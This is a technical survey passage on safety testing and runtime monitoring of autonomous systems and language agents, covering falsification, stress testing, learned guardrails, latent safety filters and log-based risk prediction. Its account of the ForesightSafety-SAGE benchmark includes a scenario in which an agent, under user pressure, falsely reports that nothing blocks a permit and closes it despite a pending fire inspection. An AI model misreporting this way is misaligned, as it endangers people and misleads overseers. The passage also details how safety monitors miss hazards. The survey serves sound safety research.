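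Suppose a purchasing agent must follow the rule that the balance never falls below 100. If $b_t$ is the balance at step $t$, the score is the smallest margin at any step:

$$\rho = \min_t\,(b_t - 100)$$

The agent starts with 400, spends 220 and then spends 50. Its balances are 400, 180 and 130, so the margins are 300, 80 and 30, and the score is 30. With the same spending from a start of 350, the balances are 350, 130 and 80. The score is −20, so this start is a counterexample. Lowering the start by 50 lowered the score by 50, and the program can use this change to choose which direction to search. With this spending, every start below 370 breaks the rule.

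Other rules work similarly. "Always" takes the lowest margin over time and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign. Let $\rho(x_0, w)$ be the score of a run that starts in state $x_0$ and meets disturbances $w$, such as gusts of wind for an aircraft or tool errors for an agent. The program looks for

$$\min_{x_0,\,w}\ \rho(x_0, w)$$

and can stop as soon as it finds any negative score.

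### Choosing the next run

S-TaLiRo, a well-known falsification tool, uses general-purpose search methods such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes, keeps those that lower the score, and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) added a second stage. This stage finds the critical time, when the run came closest to breaking the rule, and uses the system's equations to calculate which small changes to the start and the inputs would bring the system closer to failure at that moment. A language agent has no such equations, so only the trial-and-error search carries over directly.

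The run with the lowest score is not always the most useful one to find. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many settings a search can almost always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment and cause a crash that we could not avoid. Their method looks for the most likely path into the failure set $F$:

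$$\max_{w_0,\dots,w_t} P(s_0, w_0, \dots, s_t, w_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in F$$

Suppose an agent loses data if a server times out twice in a row, and each timeout has a probability of 1 in 10. It also loses data if the server times out once while a colleague deletes the only backup, and the deletion has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If these events are independent, the first path has a probability of 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 100,000. Adaptive stress testing would return the first path, even if the second loses more data and so has a lower robustness score.

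Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for likely near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. They also developed a version of the search that looks for encounters in which the new system fails but an older one does not. This version gives some information about whether failures were avoidable, because the older system's success shows that some way of acting would have worked against the same disturbances.

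Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, extended the search to a continuous range of starting states. In their simulation, a car starts 26 to 44 metres from a pedestrian crossing and approaches it at 8 to 14 m/s. They trained a single neural network that can look for a likely collision from any starting state in this range, whereas an earlier version needed a new search for each one.

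Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for every disturbance. When these probabilities are hard to estimate, *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) guides the search with a classifier trained on states that people labelled as dangerous. In one highway scenario, this raised the median share of unsafe steps in the discovered failures from 21% to 32%.

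Another approach automatically marks a state as critical if its best action is much better than the average one. This tends to miss states in the unavoidable-failure set $U$, because when a crash is certain, all the actions look about equally bad. It can also flag a safe state, such as driving steadily with cars on both sides, because most other actions would cause a crash.

### Language models as falsifiers

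A language model can read the rule and guess what might break it, whereas a numerical search program has no information to guide its first run. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak tested this in September 2026 with GPT-5 mini on 21 rules for simulated systems. The model received the rule, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent simulations with their scores and the system's behaviour at the critical time. It then proposed one new input.

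One rule required a car's speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Pressing the throttle fully at first and then releasing it gave a top speed of 119.6 in that period and a score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout broke the rule, with a top speed of 120.2 and a score of about −0.2.

The model had ten attempts at each rule, with up to 100 simulations per attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared it with tools from a 2025 competition that allowed 1,500 simulations. The model ranked first on 14 of the 21 rules, including two ties. For six rules, all ten attempts broke the rule on the first simulation. The table gives the number of successful attempts, followed by the average number of simulations they took.

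| System and rule | Best competition tool | GPT-5 mini | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, speed limit | 10 of 10 (4.8) | 10 of 10 (1.0) | 0 of 10 |
| Neural network controller, rule NNx | 10 of 10 (192.3) | 10 of 10 (1.0) | 0 of 10 |
| Chasing cars, rule CCx | 10 of 10 (110.5) | 10 of 10 (9.0) | 7 of 10 (338.1) |
| Car, gear rule AT54 | 10 of 10 (2.4) | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 (932.0) |
| Neural network controller, rule NN | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 1 of 10 (97.0) | 10 of 10 (38.6) |
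| Steam condenser | 10 of 10 (45.1) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Much of the advantage seems to come from the names. With only numbered inputs and scores, the smaller GPT-5 nano needed an average of 25.2 simulations to violate the car's speed limit. With the rule and words such as "throttle" and "brake" added, it needed an average of 1.4. But GPT-5 nano broke NNx on its first simulation even without the names, probably because its default guess happened to be a counterexample.

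GPT-5 mini never found an input that broke either of two rules about gears. Because a car is always in one gear or another, the score stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, until it suddenly changes, so it doesn't show small improvements. FReaK, a tool that builds and searches a simplified model of the system, found an input that broke one of these rules in an average of 2.4 simulations, so the counterexamples were not especially hard to find by other means. GPT-5 mini was also slow, taking about 82 seconds to propose and simulate each new input on the car's rules. These results are good evidence that language models can reduce the number of compute-heavy simulations needed when inputs have meaningful names, but none of the systems tested was a language agent.

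### A failed run may have been avoidable

In the test of the car's speed limit, the search program controlled the throttle and brake. It showed that a driver can exceed 120, but a driver could also have kept the car parked. Falsification in general shows only that one run from a state fails, whereas a state is in the unavoidable-failure set only if every allowed way of acting fails. If $\pi_0$ is the policy under test and $\Pi$ is the set of allowed policies, the two claims are:

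$$\text{counterexample:} \quad \text{for } \pi_0, \text{ some } w \text{ makes the run from } s \text{ fail}$$

$$\text{unavoidable failure:} \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi, \text{ some } w \text{ makes the run from } s \text{ fail}$$

In the purchasing example, the agent started with 350 and could spend up to 250 without breaking the rule. It spent 270, which scores −20 whether or not the start was safe. If the agent could have spent 20 less, the start was safe and the agent made a mistake. If it had to spend the whole 270 on bills and could not raise more money, the start was in $U$.

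To tell whether a failure was avoidable, researchers can search for a way to avoid failure from each state that falsification finds. Researchers in AI planning developed this idea to avoid blaming a policy for failures it could not prevent. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, call a state a bug only if another policy would do better from it. They note that earlier testing methods checked only whether the policy failed.

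Their results show how much this second check matters. They used random walks to generate states for ten planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering goods, and ran learned policies from those states. In six of the problems, agents can undo the effects of every action, so a solution always existed and every failure was avoidable. Three others contained dead ends. Exact checks found that a solution existed for only 4.6%, 1.1% and 0% of the states from which the policy failed in these problems, so all or nearly all of those failures were unavoidable. In the tenth problem, the policy never failed. Because the states came from random walks, these figures do not show how often a policy would reach a dead end on its own.

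For most problems, no exact check is available. Steinmetz and colleagues tried a limited search that explores every choice of the next two actions, then lets the original policy continue. It found an escape from 98% of the failed states in a transport problem, but from only 20% in a problem that required visiting every location on a grid. All of these states had escapes, so a state may still be safe even if a limited search finds none. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, found avoidable failures much faster by comparing related states. For example, if an agent keeps its balance above 100 when it starts with 300 but not when it starts with 350, it could have avoided the failure by spending as it did in the first run.

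### Finding the step that made failure unavoidable

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, combine both searches. They use the worst-case definition, so a state is safe if some policy avoids failure whatever chance events occur. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the policy in a simulator and, whenever chance could lead to several results, favour those that look closest to failure.
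2. Once a run has failed, go through its states from last to first and search each for a policy that would have stayed safe.
3. Report any action that could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. They call this a fault.

We can apply steps 2 and 3 to the purchasing run that started with 350. The final balance of 80 is a failure. At 130, the agent could have skipped the purchase of 50, so that state was safe and the second purchase was the fault. Suppose instead that the first purchase was a machine with a compulsory service fee of 50. Then the state at 130 was already unsafe. If the agent could have bought a cheaper machine, the start was still safe and the first purchase was the fault. Both versions have the same balances and the same robustness score.

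Jain and colleagues tested small neural networks on problems such as sliding-tile puzzles, balancing a pole, and driving a truck along a line without passing either end. Their best method found a fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one per run. The other 14% may include runs that started in an unsafe state and runs where the search ran out of time or memory.

Finding a safe alternative usually took a fraction of a second, but proving that none existed could take much longer because the program had to rule out every policy. These searches also need a complete model of what each action can do.

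*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) applies the same kind of check to whole tasks, using a planner independent of the agent to look for a solution. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, the agent was at fault. If the planner also fails, the task may be impossible, or the planner may have missed a longer solution because it searches only to a limited depth.

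Another approach looks for dangerous states along a successful path. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a program tries one action after another, backing up whenever it reaches a failure, until it completes the task. It then marks each state on the successful path where it had first tried a different action and failed. These boundary states are useful for testing because the agent can still succeed from them but is close to failure. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues that a successful path may be hard to find in a complex environment, and that the method can miss dangers far from that path.

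### Generating tests for language agents

Recent work on language agents uses language models to write new situations and then runs agents in them, because nobody has a complete model of the environment or a full list of policies to search. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) starts from a failed run and uses a language model to explain the error and the condition that triggered it. The model then writes "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. For example, if an agent calculated a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the required report, a sibling might require it to query a database and save the result in a different format.

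Across 22 combinations of model and agent software, Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures and sorted them into 536 descriptions of shared errors. They proposed 239 explanations for sibling testing and tested 119 of them before the search budget ran out:

| Result of the sibling tests | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings | 20 (17%) |
| Error recurred in fewer siblings | 26 (22%) |
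| Error recurred in no sibling | 48 (40%) |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 (21%) |

A convincing account of one failed run is therefore often a poor guide to other situations. But the verdicts are less certain than they look. The agent had three attempts at each sibling, and a single recurrence in those three was enough to count. If an error occurs independently in 10% of runs, the chance that it never appears in three siblings is

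$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

An error that occurs in 30% of runs would reach the two-thirds threshold about 73% of the time. So an error in the top row of the table may still not occur in most runs, and one in the third row may be an uncommon but general problem.

ProbeAgent also mostly finds avoidable failures. Huang and colleagues test an agent on a new task only after a reference solution has passed it, which shows that the starting state is safe for at least one way of acting. In nine environments where every tested agent failed, the reference solutions passed. This requirement makes the tool useful for finding faults in agents, but by design it excludes most of the states from which no agent could succeed.

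*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) generates situations by type of risk. For each of 16 types, experts wrote seven scenarios, and GPT-5.4 used them to write 100 more. After filtering, 67 remained for each type, or 1,072 in total. During each test, GPT-5.4 also plays a user who pressures the agent to do something unsafe.

In one scenario, an agent has a summary stating that a building passed all its inspections, but the original records show that a fire inspection is still pending. The agent checks the records and sees the problem but, under pressure from the user, reports that nothing is blocking approval and closes the permit.

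Jia and colleagues tested 12 agents on every scenario, once with a prompt that emphasised trust and once with a warning about the limits of the agent's authority. Language-model judges marked an average of 47.1% of the episodes as unsafe. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but above 80% for the much older Llama 3.3. Among the types of risk, misleading context had the highest unsafe rate, at 77.9%, followed by instability over long tasks, at 71.5%. However, the main test stopped after four turns, so it provides little evidence about tasks that are long in the usual sense.

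The 47.1% is a share of runs, so it doesn't measure how many of the starting states were unsafe. The scenarios include a safe way to behave as well as a risky one, and in the permit example the agent could have left the permit open. The low failure rates for the two Claude models also suggest that most of the failures were avoidable. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, played the user and acted as the main judge, so its blind spots could affect all three parts of the test. Three other models agreed with its judgments and with each other in roughly 85% or more of cases.

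### What is still missing for language agents

Neither ProbeAgent nor ForesightSafety-SAGE scores how close a passed run came to failure. In the permit example, the permit stays open until the agent closes it, so a score based on the permit alone would not change until then. The language-model falsifier had trouble with gears for the same reason. A developer could count the remaining safeguards, such as usable backups or required approvals, but these counts would also change in jumps.

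Another problem is that the combined score depends on the units of each quantity. Suppose an agent is 30 dollars above its minimum balance and has 20 minutes more than it needs. Since "and" takes the lower score, the combined score is 20, and the search focuses on reducing the time margin. If the developer records time in seconds, the time margin becomes 1,200, the combined score becomes 30, and the search focuses on reducing the money margin instead. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection to search methods that rely on distances between states, because it is unclear how to measure distance when variables have different types and scales. An agent's state is an extreme case because it mixes files, text, permissions and time.

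A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Waga notes that engineers learn very little from a failed falsification attempt, even in physical systems where they know the range of every input. A set of 1,072 scenarios covers an unknown fraction of the situations an agent could face, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot include every kind of failure.

A method from planning could help measure coverage. Steinmetz and colleagues kept a new test state only if it contained a fact, or a pair of facts, that no earlier one had contained. This usually led them to more separate groups of bugs. If a developer summarised an agent's state as 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be 190 pairs of facts, each with four possible combinations of answers. Tests could cover all 760 combinations but might still miss a failure that requires three particular facts at once.

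A generated situation may be one that no agent would reach, or it may contradict itself. Huang and colleagues made 1,451 attempts to build a test and had to reject the result in at least 68% of them. The most common fault, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Adaptive stress testing uses probabilities to avoid unlikely disturbances, but developers rarely have reliable probabilities for what users will write or which tools will fail. They could instead start from checkpoints saved during real runs and change one thing at a time, such as a permission or the time left. Most of the resulting states would be realistic, but the search would cover only situations close to those that agents have already reached.

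## How can the states that make failure unavoidable be computed or learned?

Reachability analysis works backwards from failures, whereas falsification searches forwards from a starting state. It finds the unavoidable-failure set, which contains every state that leads to failure whatever the agent does. This set can be computed exactly for a small system with known rules. For anything as large as a language agent, researchers train a neural network to estimate it.

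### The best achievable margin

Let $\ell(s)$ be the margin to failure in state $s$, which is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. For the purchasing agent in the previous section, the margin was the balance minus 100, and the robustness score was the lowest margin during one run. The safety value function is the highest such score that any policy could achieve from $s$:

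$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The minimum finds the worst moment of a run, and the maximum finds the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If $V(s)$ is negative, even that policy enters the failure set at some point, so every other policy does too. The unavoidable-failure set $U$ is therefore the set of states with a negative value. (Some papers reverse the signs. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), a value of zero or less means that the agent can stay safe.)

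Computing $V$ does not require a search through whole policies. The worst moment of a run is either now or later, which gives a recursion:

$$V(s) = \min\{\, \ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a)) \,\}$$

As before, $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, leaving chance aside.

### Working backwards through the database example

In the earlier database example, the tables are intact in state A, the backup has three hours left in B and one hour left in D, and the data is lost in C. From A, the agent can leave the tables alone and stay in A, or drop them and move to B. From B, it can restore the backup and return to A, or wait two hours and reach D. From D, every action leads to C, because a restore takes two hours.

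We give C a margin of −1 and the other states a margin of 1. Each state's value starts equal to its margin. In each round, we apply the recursion to all four states, using the previous round's values.

| State | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | min{1, max(1, 1)} = 1 | min{1, max(1, 1)} = 1 |
| B | 1 | min{1, max(1, 1)} = 1 | min{1, max(1, −1)} = 1 |
| D | 1 | min{1, −1} = −1 | min{1, −1} = −1 |
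| C | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Round 2 changes nothing, so the calculation stops with D and C in $U$. This matches the earlier answer for any agent with these tools. If we remove the restore tool, B also turns negative in round 2, because its only remaining path leads to D. Each round extends $U$ backwards by one action. A stays positive because the agent can still leave the tables alone.

The same method works for a particular agent if we replace the maximum with the value of the action that agent would choose. For an agent that always waits in B, the value of B becomes −1 even though the restore tool exists.

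Starting from the margins avoids a false solution to the recursion. If we had started with all four values at −1, they would also have satisfied the recursion, because every state would lead to another with a value of −1.

### Why large problems need an approximation

The calculation needs a value for every state. A system described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one described by 50 has about $10^{15}$. An agent's text is far larger. In one of the experiments below, a short description of a road scene becomes a table of 370 by 1,024 numbers inside the model. The calculation also needs the function $f$, and *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) points out that tool-using agents come with logs instead of such a model. (A later section covers safety bounds built from those logs.)

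Reinforcement learning can avoid both problems if there is a simulator to practise in. A neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ and then acting as safely as possible. After each simulated step from $s$ to $s'$, the training program moves the estimate towards a target:

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\, \ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\}$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, removes the false solutions. Each exact update shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, so only one can satisfy the equation.

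Discounting also makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose failure is certain in $n$ steps, with a margin of 1 until then and −1 afterwards. The discounted value is

$$1 - 2\gamma^n$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is negative for failures up to 68 steps away but positive for more distant ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is six steps. Even an exact discounted calculation can therefore classify a doomed state as safe, though never a safe state as doomed, while a neural network can make both mistakes.

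### Dead ends in intensive care

Medical researchers have no simulator they can trust and cannot experiment on patients, so Fatemi and colleagues used hospital records to learn which states are dead ends, where death is certain whatever the treatment. They trained one network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, so it estimates the negative of the lowest achievable probability of death. They trained a second with a reward of +1 for recovery, so it estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery. In a dead end, the exact values are −1 and 0. Both networks make errors, so the second serves as a check on the first.

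The records covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 1,881 of them died. For each four-hour period, the records listed 44 measurements and one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The team tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors whose records it had held back from training.

The networks red-flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They also identified 2.7% of non-survivors as already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If these last percentages refer to all the test patients, they correspond to about eight people who died and five who survived. Longer-lasting flags separated the groups better, with 32.6% of non-survivors staying flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

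The standard for a red flag is much weaker than the definition of a dead end. The first network's threshold was −0.25, so a state could be flagged when its estimated minimum risk of death was only 25%. Fatemi and colleagues chose this threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms, and they warn doctors not to treat a flag as proof of a dead end. They also count as deaths cases in which a patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. From the records alone, a network cannot distinguish patients who had no chance of survival from those whose treatment stopped because everyone believed they had none.

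The flags are better evidence that risk was rising. The team compared 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around their first flag. The two groups had similar estimated values until that flag, and the estimates began to fall four to eight hours before it. By the networks' estimates, better treatments than the ones given were available at that time, but nobody tested whether they would have saved anyone.

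### A learned guardrail for language agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya and colleagues use the safety value function to protect language agents. An agent never sees the full state, so they define the safe set over its internal representation, the model's encoding of its recent observations and actions. A representation is safe if some policy can keep the situation it represents out of the failure set forever. One representation may fit several real situations, and a strict definition would require all of them to stay safe. For simplicity, the paper treats each representation as a single best estimate of the real situation.

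The ReGuard guardrail combines a monitor with a fallback policy. The monitor estimates the value of each action the agent proposes, and the action goes ahead if that value is positive. Otherwise, the fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest estimated value. Both parts come from one small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained in simulators. The model takes text as input but learns from outcomes such as collisions. ReGuard needs no access to the agent's own network, so the same guardrail can protect different agents.

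In the driving experiment, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. The controller reads a text description and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each system controlled the car the whole time.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, but with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
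| Model trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models were not trained for this task and are now old, so their scores are a weak comparison. ReGuard's monitor also underestimated the risk, warning about only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover.

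Pandya and colleagues next let other language models drive, with ReGuard taking over only when its monitor raised an alarm. For comparison, they trained a different monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a collision, and paired it with a fallback policy that reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it drove the whole way. This pair did little better than no guardrail, because its warnings often came after a collision had become unavoidable. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every model it protected. Since the other fallback policy could clearly drive, this is good evidence that monitors should look further ahead than the next action.

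The short-sighted monitor had the lowest failure rate of all when it simply stopped the run, but only because the simulation ended before the car could hit anything.

The shopping experiment shows how an unsafe state can look like progress. An agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. Suppose a cart holds items costing $40, $30, $30 and $10, and the agent can remove only two. Removing the $40 item and a $30 item leaves $40, which is within budget. If the agent removes the $10 item first, the total falls from $110 to $100, but the lowest total it can then reach is $60. The current margin (budget minus total) improves from −$60 to −$50, while the best achievable margin falls from +$10 to −$10.

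ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without extra training. Three small Llama models succeeded with four or five. With only eight carts, this difference could be due to chance. The tie with GPT-4o suggests that a capable model may not need a learned value function for such a simple problem.

In the driver-assistance experiment, the guardrail could only give verbal advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. One version of the driver had no particular personality, and the other listened only to advice that seemed urgent. When ReGuard gave advice only in danger, the first driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and the second's from 26.4% to 41.6%. It gave advice in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the experiment mostly tests whether the guardrail could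 persuade the driver rather than whether it could find a safe action.

The paper offers no formal guarantee, and the method needs a simulator that reliably detects harm. A collision is easy to simulate, but it would be much harder to build a simulator that detects whether an email has leaked a secret or a deletion has destroyed the last copy of a file.

### Text generation as a moving state

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the idea to text generation. The state is the model's internal representation of its latest token (a word or part of a word), and the failure set contains the states in which a classifier judges the text offensive. The available actions are small changes to this representation. The paper defines a state as unsafe only if offensive text follows no matter which of these changes are made.

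That is not the set they compute, however. For both monitoring and steering, they leave out the choice of action and assume that the model always picks its most likely next token:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_t$ is the representation at token $t$, and $T$ is the end of the text. This recursion has no maximum, so it gives $U_{\text{this}}$, the unsafe states for this model under this way of choosing tokens, rather than $U_{\text{any}}$.

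The paper's steering results show how different the two sets are. When the monitor raised an alarm, the system tried small changes to the representation and kept the one with the highest estimated value. For prompts that had led to offensive text, this made 54% to 85% of the responses inoffensive, depending on the model. In those cases, actions that the definition allows could prevent failure. The same classifier supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the system may have partly learned to avoid whatever that classifier detects. Some of the steered text was harmless but made little sense.

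The monitor flagged offensive responses about seven to ten tokens ahead on average. With Llama2-7b, it correctly identified 98.5% of offensive responses and 75.0% of inoffensive ones. But only 14% of that model's responses to one set of test prompts were offensive. If the monitor were equally accurate on those prompts, only 39% of its alarms would be correct. The other 61% would flag states that lead to acceptable text even without steering.

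### Learned safety filters for robots

Most current work on learning unsafe states from images or text is in robotics, where the systems are known as latent safety filters. They usually rely on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. The filter can then be trained on the world model's predictions, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used this method to teach a robot to avoid spilling Skittles. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes how many of these systems also train a second network to recognise failures. In those systems, the failure set, the effects of actions and the safety values are all estimates.

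Recent filters are more flexible than that first one, but many failures still occur with them. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box". When a robot arm had to move a block, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, whether it received exact object positions or camera images. When the arm had to wipe a table, collisions fell from 84% to 48% with exact positions but only to 72% with images. The filter also reduced the success rate in the block task from 100% to 60% with exact positions and to 40% with images.

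The same study tested how well eleven vision-language models could judge whether a robot had already broken its instruction. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of failures. The researchers therefore took the failure margins from the simulator, a source that would not be available in an ordinary kitchen.

In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots with different bodies. Collisions fell from 64.1% of runs to 39.8% on the robots used in training and 49.8% on a robot the filter had never controlled. This is some evidence that knowledge of unsafe states can carry over to a new body, although collisions remained frequent on all the robots.

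The world model a filter learns from can also be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as in training when it entered a slippery area. Existing filters kept predicting that the car was safe until it was too late to avoid an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest safety value among them. In the slippery area, its safety estimate fell early enough for the car to steer away. The method guarantees a limit on how often prediction errors exceed the range considered, but not on how often the car crashes.

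### When different situations look alike

A learned representation can also leave out a fact that determines whether the state is safe. Suppose the database agent's context does not include when the backup expires. States B and D then look identical, so any filter that uses only the context must give them the same value. If that value is positive, the filter misses the danger in D, and if it is negative, the filter raises a false alarm in B. The agent should start restoring at once in both states, so a fallback policy could still act correctly, but a monitor could not tell whether someone needs to call an operator.

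Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, found a similar gap between learning which action prevents failure and learning when to take it. A robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter with only an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time. A third filter, trained to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera. But it did so at widely varying temperatures, often earlier than necessary, because it still couldn't detect how hot the wax was.

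Developers can make a filter more cautious to compensate for missing information, but the filter will then block more safe actions. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They compared a filter that had a touch sensor with one that had only a camera, and adjusted both to allow about the same rate of spills. With a full bottle, each filter let the robot spill rice in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

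In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse in order to block hazardous ones. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can block the hazard only by refusing all ten. The "overlap" is the share of all safe actions that lie in cells with at least one hazard. They prove that such a filter must refuse at least this share of safe actions to block every hazard in the data.

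One study tested three representations in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that appeared only in the camera images. An action counted as hazardous if the ball hit something during it or while braking afterwards, so steering might have avoided some of the hazards. The results in the last four columns come from trained filters that can make different decisions within a cell, each set to accept about 2% of hazards.

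| Representation | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The world model's representation retained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. The separate network, which received the same images, distinguished the two scenes in 86% of pairs. The images contained the information, but the world model's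 training did little to preserve it because it rewarded predicting the model's own next latent state. A language model's internal representation could have the same weakness, since its training rewards predicting text.

The 2% limit comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that works with any representation. The researchers scored 598 hazards held out from training and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest danger score. A new hazard then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold, if it comes from the same distribution as those 598. This guarantee is much weaker than the one an exact calculation of $V$ would give. It is an average over all hazards, so the first filter could meet it while accepting 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. It also does not yet extend to actions chosen by a planner, because the calibration hazards came from random actions. And it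 applies to only one hazardous action at a time. If an agent proposed 50 of them and the filter's errors were independent, a 2% error rate would give a 64% chance that the filter accepted at least one.

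## Can logs show which states are dangerous while an agent runs?

Most developers have no simulator that reliably detects harm, but they have logs of past runs. They can use these logs to count how often runs that reached a given kind of state went on to break a rule, and a monitor can look up that frequency during a new run. The frequency describes only the agents and tasks in the logs.

### From a transcript to a probability

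Two transcripts are almost never identical, so counting requires a state abstraction, a short list of recorded facts that stands in for the full state. SafetyDrift, Dhodapkar and Pishori's method for predicting violations, records three facts after each step: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (four levels), and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). These levels combine into 60 possible states. Twelve ordered rules assign each state a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

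In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. If customer emails count as sensitive, the rules give these levels:

| Step | Most sensitive data | Most powerful tool | Can be undone? | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the customer database | Internal | Reading | Yes | Safe |
| Reads customer emails | Sensitive | Reading | Yes | Mild |
| Saves the data to a file | Sensitive | File writing | Yes | Mild |
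| Sends a summary through an outside email service | Sensitive | Network | No | Violated |

The next step is to count how often runs move between levels. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of logged steps that took a run from level $i$ to level $j$, the estimated probability of that move is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

Suppose the logs contain 100 steps that began in a certain risky state. The run stayed in that state in 70 of them and broke a rule in the other 30, so the estimated probabilities are 0.7 for staying and 0.3 for breaking a rule. A violation such as sending a forbidden email can't be undone, so the violated state leads only to itself. This model is an absorbing Markov chain. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current one, and "absorbing" means that runs never leave certain states once they enter them.

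To find the probability of a violation within $h$ steps, we multiply the table of probabilities by itself $h$ times. Here the result is simple, because a run avoids a violation only by staying in the risky state every time:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{risk within } h \text{ steps} = 1 - 0.7^h$$

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
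| Risk of a violation | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 83% | 88% |

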